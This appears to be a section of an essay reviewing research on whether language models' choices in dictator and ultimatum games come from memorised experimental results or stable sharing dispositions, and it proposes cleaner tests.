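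### Training text as prior exposure

Like Ruth, a language model is neither a naive participant nor one with experience of playing the game. Researchers normally start a new session for each question, so the model retains nothing from the previous one.

When choosing how much to transfer, a model might repeat a figure from its training text, such as the human average of about 28%, the popular even split, or the textbook prediction of zero. It might also draw on writing about sharing that has nothing to do with experiments. Companies train their models further to give answers that people like, and Cook and colleagues suspect this makes the models favor choices that look fair.

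Experimenters often make the game easy to recognize. One prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) opens with "Standard allocation experiment." It then gives the model an "endowment" to share with "another anonymous participant in the experiment". A student who had taken one course in behavioral economics would recognize this as the dictator game.

Models recognize such games. Cook and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning often referred to known results from economics, and they acknowledge that they didn't try to separate this knowledge from the models' preferences. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), however, asked six models to explain their offers in the ultimatum game and concluded in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* that copying from published experiments played little or no role. But a model can be influenced by a text without mentioning it.

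There is also evidence against the models simply copying human averages. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 openly available models and found that none had an average dictator transfer within 5 points of the human 28%. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiments, GPT-5 mini offered an average of only 7.5% in the ultimatum game, which is close to the textbook answer. The even splits in dictator games are close to the answer most people call fair. The models could have memorized either answer.

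### Disguised and altered games

If a model gives half only because it recognizes the dictator game, it should behave differently when researchers disguise the game. Cook and colleagues rewrote the division of money as other tasks, such as a currency exchange, and the models became more self-interested. This fits the idea that recognition produces the even splits, but a currency exchange also removes the social setting. A person who would share a windfall with a stranger would not give half of it to a bank teller, even if they had never heard of the dictator game.

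*GT-HarmBench* (2026) made games more recognizable by adding explicit numerical payoffs to realistic stories about cooperation and conflict, and this pushed models toward self-interest. Models therefore became more selfish both when one study hid the game and when another highlighted the game theory. Recall can explain both results only if models remember generous human participants in the first study and the textbook prediction in the second. A simpler explanation is that models share more when the text describes a social situation than when it reads like a calculation, although the two studies used different games and models.

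Horton and colleagues checked for memorization with a 1986 survey question about whether a store could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods, and had GPT-4 write versions meant to produce different answers. The main patterns persisted, so the model is unlikely to have merely memorized answers about snow shovels, but it could still have learned from many texts that people resent such price increases.

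Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the ultimatum game so that the remembered answer would be wrong. In the ordinary game, people often reject offers below about a third of the money. In his version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100, so a responder who wanted the most points should reject anything below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 therefore distinguished models that remembered the human threshold from models that worked out the new one.

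Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, consistently rejected offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Another rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were applying the human threshold. Most models followed neither pattern. One accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models whether they recognized the games, and their answers didn't predict how they played.

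This is the cleanest of these experiments, but it tested responders in an ultimatum game, who have a payoff to maximize. It can't show whether a dictator's even split comes from memory, because an even split isn't a mistake for a dictator who prefers it, whatever the payoffs.

### A cleaner test

A better dictator game test would use amounts for which a remembered answer and concern for the recipient lead to different transfers. For example, if the dictator has 100 units and the recipient already has 60, giving 20 leaves both with 80.

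| Basis for the answer | Recipient starts with nothing | Recipient starts with 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook prediction | 0 | 0 |
| Remembered human average | 28 | 28 |
| Remembered rule to give half | 50 | 50 |
| Preference for equal payoffs | 50 | 20 |

Researchers could present both versions in the usual language of experiments and again as an everyday story, such as one about two workshops with different amounts of paint. Unlike in the currency exchange, the recipient in the story would still benefit from the gift. A model with a stable preference for equality should give 20 units in both wordings when the recipient starts with 60. If it gave 20 in the story but 50 in the experiment, the likely reason would be its knowledge of the game. Researchers could also vary the reason for giving. In one game in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the model has previously caused the other player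 to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back.

Researchers could also manipulate exposure, which is hard to do with people because they cannot be made to forget what they have learned. They could train one copy of a model on invented articles reporting that dictators usually give 70%, and an identical copy on articles reporting 10%. If the copies then gave different amounts, this would show that published results can affect transfers. A small model trained from scratch on text that never mentions these games would be closer to a naive participant.

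### A disposition or a response to a prompt

Some results suggest that models have stable dispositions. Claude and DeepSeek stayed near an even split across different amounts, currencies and system prompts. Zhang and colleagues' adjustment shifted choices in several games in the same direction. In three other games, Bin Tareaf found that changing only the form of the instructions, such as reversing the order of two options, made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing their content did so in 56 of 111. People also respond to content, as they did when List added an option to take money.

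But the exceptions are hard to reconcile with a settled preference. Reversing the order of two options cut one model's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, the larger of two Llama models offered about 92% of $10 when playing for itself against another AI, but recommended offering only about 20% when advising a person.

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* treats a model's preferences as assigned by the prompt. On this view, a model's generosity depends on the role it is given. This goes a little too far, because models also behave in characteristic ways when the prompt assigns no role. A model only ever responds to prompts, so its disposition can only be whatever stays the same across many of them.

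A model that learned to share from text could still have a disposition to share. Most people learn that sharing is good from parents, teachers and stories, and we don't call their generosity recall. The important question is whether the model adjusts how much it gives when the facts change, for example by giving 20 units to a recipient who already has 60. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that many models tend to answer "half" when a prompt describes two parties and a sum of money, which is narrower than a claim of altruism. This tendency may not hold for the most advanced models, since most of these experiments used small or older ones.
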